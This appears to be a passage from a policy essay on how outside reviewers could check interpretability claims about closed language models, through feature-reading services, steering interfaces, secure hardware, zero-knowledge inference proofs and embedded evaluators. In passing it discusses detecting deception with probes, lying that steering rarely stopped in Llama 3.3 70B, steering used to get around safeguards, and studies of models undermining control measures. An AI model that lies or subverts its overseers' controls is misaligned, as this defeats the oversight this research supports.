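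Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those probes need activations, which independent reviewers usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability is enough by itself yet, and they recommend using probes and experiments that change activations rather than relying on SAEs. A reviewer negotiating access should therefore ask for activations as well as feature readings.

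Their assessment is based on the access that outside evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Since then, developers have begun to allow more access, and new technical methods could make some of the missing checks possible even if the weights aren't released.

### Feature readings on text the reviewer chooses

The simplest substitute for the weights is a service that runs the closed model on a reviewer's text and returns the feature activations. No developer is known to offer one for a closed language model.

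1. The developer publishes the dictionary, the layer, the model version, any rescaling and the cutoff above which a feature counts as active. It also publishes hashes of the dictionary and the weights.
2. The reviewer then writes her texts, so the developer can't have adjusted the dictionary to suit them. She publishes a hash of the texts before sending them, which prevents her from quietly dropping unfavourable results.
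3. She sends the texts, including honest passages with suspicious words, repeated passages, and pairs that begin with the same sentence.
4. The developer runs the model and returns every active feature on every token. It also returns the squared reconstruction error and the squared distance from a fixed average activation, so that she can estimate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).
5. She looks for contradictions in the readings and compares some of the model's replies with those from the public service.
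6. Both sides keep the texts, readings and software settings, so that an evaluator with the weights can repeat the run later.

This kind of access would let an outsider test a label on new text, but she would have to trust that the developer used the stated model and reported the readings honestly. Publishing a hash commits the developer to a file but doesn't prove that the developer used it. Matching replies wouldn't prove this either, because a rotated copy of the model gives the same replies with different activations.

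The public encoder does allow a partial check for false readings. In a JumpReLU dictionary, let w_i be the encoder row of feature i, b_i its bias, θ_i its threshold and f_i the reported activation. For some activation x, the readings have to satisfy

w_i · x + b_i = f_i for every active feature

w_j · x + b_j ≤ θ_j for every inactive feature

If no x satisfies all of these conditions, the readings can't be genuine. For example, take three features with encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no biases and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the developer reports activations of 1 and 2 for the first two features but claims the third is off. The first two readings imply that x = (1, 2), so the third feature must have an activation of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which the developer has hidden.

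Linear programming, a standard method for solving such sets of conditions, can run the same test on a large dictionary, with a small allowance for rounding, but the test is much weaker there. If activations have 4,096 entries and 60 features are active, the equations leave at least 4,036 dimensions undetermined. The inactive features narrow the possibilities, but a forger could still look for an invented activation that fits.

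The reviewer could also use these equations to work out the developer's activations. If the developer returned the encoder's values for inactive features too, she would usually have enough equations to calculate x exactly. If it returned only the active features, she could still use the decoder to approximate x. To protect its activations, the developer could limit the number of texts or return only a few features, but with only a few features the reviewer would lose most of her ability to spot contradictions.

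An evaluator inside the company could check the service by repeating a random sample of its readings. If the developer falsified a share p of them, the chance that k checks would miss every false reading is about

(1 − p)^k

If 5% of readings were falsified, 60 checks would miss them all about 4.6% of the time. If 1% were falsified, they would miss them all 55% of the time. Sampling works well against widespread tampering, but if the conclusion depends on a few conversations, the evaluator should repeat all of them. Differences in hardware, software or batch size can slightly change the readings, so the developer needs to record all three for each run.

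### Steering through a public interface

Feature readings can't replace steering, but a developer could let a reviewer steer a closed model through a website without giving her the weights.

In September 2024, Goodfire opened a site where visitors could steer the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the system, which used an SAE that read the residual stream at layer 19. For a token in the model's answer, the system used gradients to estimate which features had done most to raise that token's score relative to the average token. Visitors could then raise or lower those features. The highest setting was the feature's largest activation in a sample of text, and the lowest was the negative of that number. As in Anthropic's steering of Claude 3 Sonnet, the system left the reconstruction error unchanged.

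Outsiders using Golden Gate Claude could choose the questions but not the feature or its strength. Goodfire's site let them choose all three. A similar site for a closed model would let a reviewer compare a deception feature with unrelated features at several strengths and see whether the model's lies change. Like users of Golden Gate Claude, the reviewer would still have to trust that the site changed the model's activations.

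Goodfire also found that raising a single feature was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, while suppressing a behaviour often required lowering several. Its dictionary contained near-duplicates that fired on similar text, and the model may have restored what suppressing one feature had removed. Another possible reason DeLeeuw and colleagues could rarely stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying is that setting one deception feature to its minimum left similar features active. A useful interface should therefore let reviewers change groups of features as well as single ones.

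Safety restrictions can conflict with this kind of testing. Before launch, Goodfire removed a significant portion of the harmful features, along with some examples, inputs and outputs. It had reason to, since steering can help people get around a model's safeguards. But a reviewer studying dangerous behaviour may need those features, and Goodfire invited safety researchers to request access to them. A developer of a closed model could do the same, with logging and limits on what approved researchers may publish.

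A company can also close the interface, as Goodfire had done with its SAE demonstration and API by February 2026. Outsiders mostly lost convenience, because Goodfire also published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone with enough hardware can combine them with Meta's public weights and repeat the steering. If the model were closed, nobody outside the company could repeat an experiment once the interface was gone. A developer should therefore keep the tested model and dictionary available for a stated period, or deposit them with an evaluator.

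### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A reviewer would not have to trust the developer as much if she could confirm which computation the developer ran. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs are two ways to do this while keeping the weights secret.

Secure hardware encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The processor hashes the software loaded at the start and signs the hash with a key that the hardware protects. An outsider can check the signature to learn which software ran. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs support this.

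A developer could load the model, the dictionary and an agreed measuring program onto such a machine. The reviewer would send encrypted texts, and the program would return feature readings, FVU or the increase in loss. It could also steer the model and return the reply. The developer would keep its weights and would not see the test texts. This could restore nearly all the checks a reviewer loses when she has only the dictionary. She would still rely on the manufacturer, the hardware's resistance to attack, and the measuring program. The program must also check the hash of the weights, or the developer could load a different model.

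A cryptographic proof lets a reviewer check a result without relying on trusted hardware, seeing the weights or repeating the run. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to one exact set of numbers without revealing them. After running the model, the developer produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype of this kind. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers involved. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE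 models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Model size | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token |
| Hardware for producing proofs | One H100 GPU with 80 GB, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed | About 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for a single request |
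| Maximum length of a request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Given these time and storage requirements, a company is unlikely to prove every reply it sends, but it could prove the replies in a safety test. A test with 5,000 conversations of 800 tokens has 4 million tokens, which would take one GPU about ten hours at 110 tokens per second. If every proof were as large as the one in the table, the proofs would take up 94 GB, and checking them one after another would take about a day. The length limit is a bigger obstacle, because many conversations and most long agent tasks exceed 1,024 tokens.

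The reviewer also needs evidence that customers receive the model she tested. FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, so a provider could answer at normal speed and later prove a random sample of replies. If the proofs matched the commitment from the safety test, they would show that the same model produced those replies. An outsider would have to choose the sample, because the provider could otherwise leave out replies from another model.

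FlashProve currently proves replies rather than feature activations. Adding a dictionary looks feasible, since an encoder is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. An encoder with 65,536 features and 5,120 weights per feature has about 336 million weights, or 2% of the parameters that Maverick uses per token. The threshold would add some computation, and someone would have to extend the proof system to cover it. In principle, a proof could establish a dictionary's FVU without revealing any activations. It could also cover a second run in which the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and so prove how much the loss increases.

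A proof of this kind would solve the problem of rotated models, because a rotated copy's weights wouldn't match the commitment. It wouldn't show how the developer trained the model, whether the texts were representative, or whether a feature's label is right.

The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, to verify the protocol's main properties and build a slow reference verifier, which agreed with the faster C++ verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may differ, and that people have to inspect the formal statements. The program that creates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. An error in it could make proofs fail or leak information about the weights, but it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false result.

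Other systems make different compromises. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes an earlier system for a DeepSeek model, whose proofs stay the same size however large the computation is. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes a method with weaker guarantees that was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on one pass through Llama 2 7B. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company Attestable announced a system in August 2026 that handles up to 16,000 tokens, though the company described its benchmarks as early results. If the system can handle that many tokens in practice, a reviewer could cover much longer conversations than FlashProve allows.

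### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can also let employees of an outside organisation work at the company, use its equipment and publish what they find. If these reviewers can read and change the model's activations, they can run every test that they could run with the weights.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper coauthored, argues that placing evaluators inside a company can provide deeper access under stronger security controls than sharing material outside it. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that serious problems can arise long before a company has a final model. A public dictionary for the released version may be little help in studying an earlier checkpoint, but an evaluator inside the company could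 train or apply a dictionary at several stages and see when a feature appeared.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also provided equipment and workspace. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese press that the team's access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment team.

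OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine alignment or control measures.

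| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | A handful of models, with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Training, evaluations and internal deployment, within agreed limits |
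| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Public reports, including an account of the conditions and limits |

These descriptions include no promise of access to activations. METR seems to have the best chance of getting it, because Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in its audits and METR's access is close to that of an internal team. But access to a risk team's tools doesn't necessarily include permission to run new experiments on a model's internals. METR would need to confirm that it can load a dictionary, read the relevant layer and steer the model.

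Transluce's terms list neither activations nor weights. Its staff can use some of their own tools on the models, which may or may not include tools that read activations. They can request more access and will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. One of Apollo Research's four areas of study is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Activations would help with that, but the team could study much of it from written reasoning alone. Goodfire has trained and published SAEs, so it has the experience to run one on the models if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

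An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access, because outsiders can't repeat its tests. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version will leave out any results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may also remove non-public information from it. Transluce can state whether these limits affected its conclusions. But if a deception feature behaved differently in an internal model than in a released one, Transluce couldn't publish the comparison.

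METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected the evidence, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

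Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for the full report on behalf of a House of Commons committee. Anthropic declined, citing commercial sensitivity. On 4 December, Byrne asked for a confidential copy instead, arguing that a reason to keep material from the public did not justify withholding it from Parliament.

Results about a particular feature may be easier to publish than METR's evidence about research speed. Reporting whether a deception feature fired in a conversation reveals little about how the company trained its model, although publishing the full dictionary would reveal more. Before testing begins, the company and the evaluator could agree on a dictionary hash and on which results the evaluator may publish, including unfavourable ones. This would fit Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026),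 which proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims.

Outside reviewers could supply the texts, and the evaluator could run the model on them, repeat a sample of the developer's earlier readings, and use the feature to steer the model. The evaluator would also need to confirm that the developer had provided the right model. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence, since they couldn't run the tests themselves.
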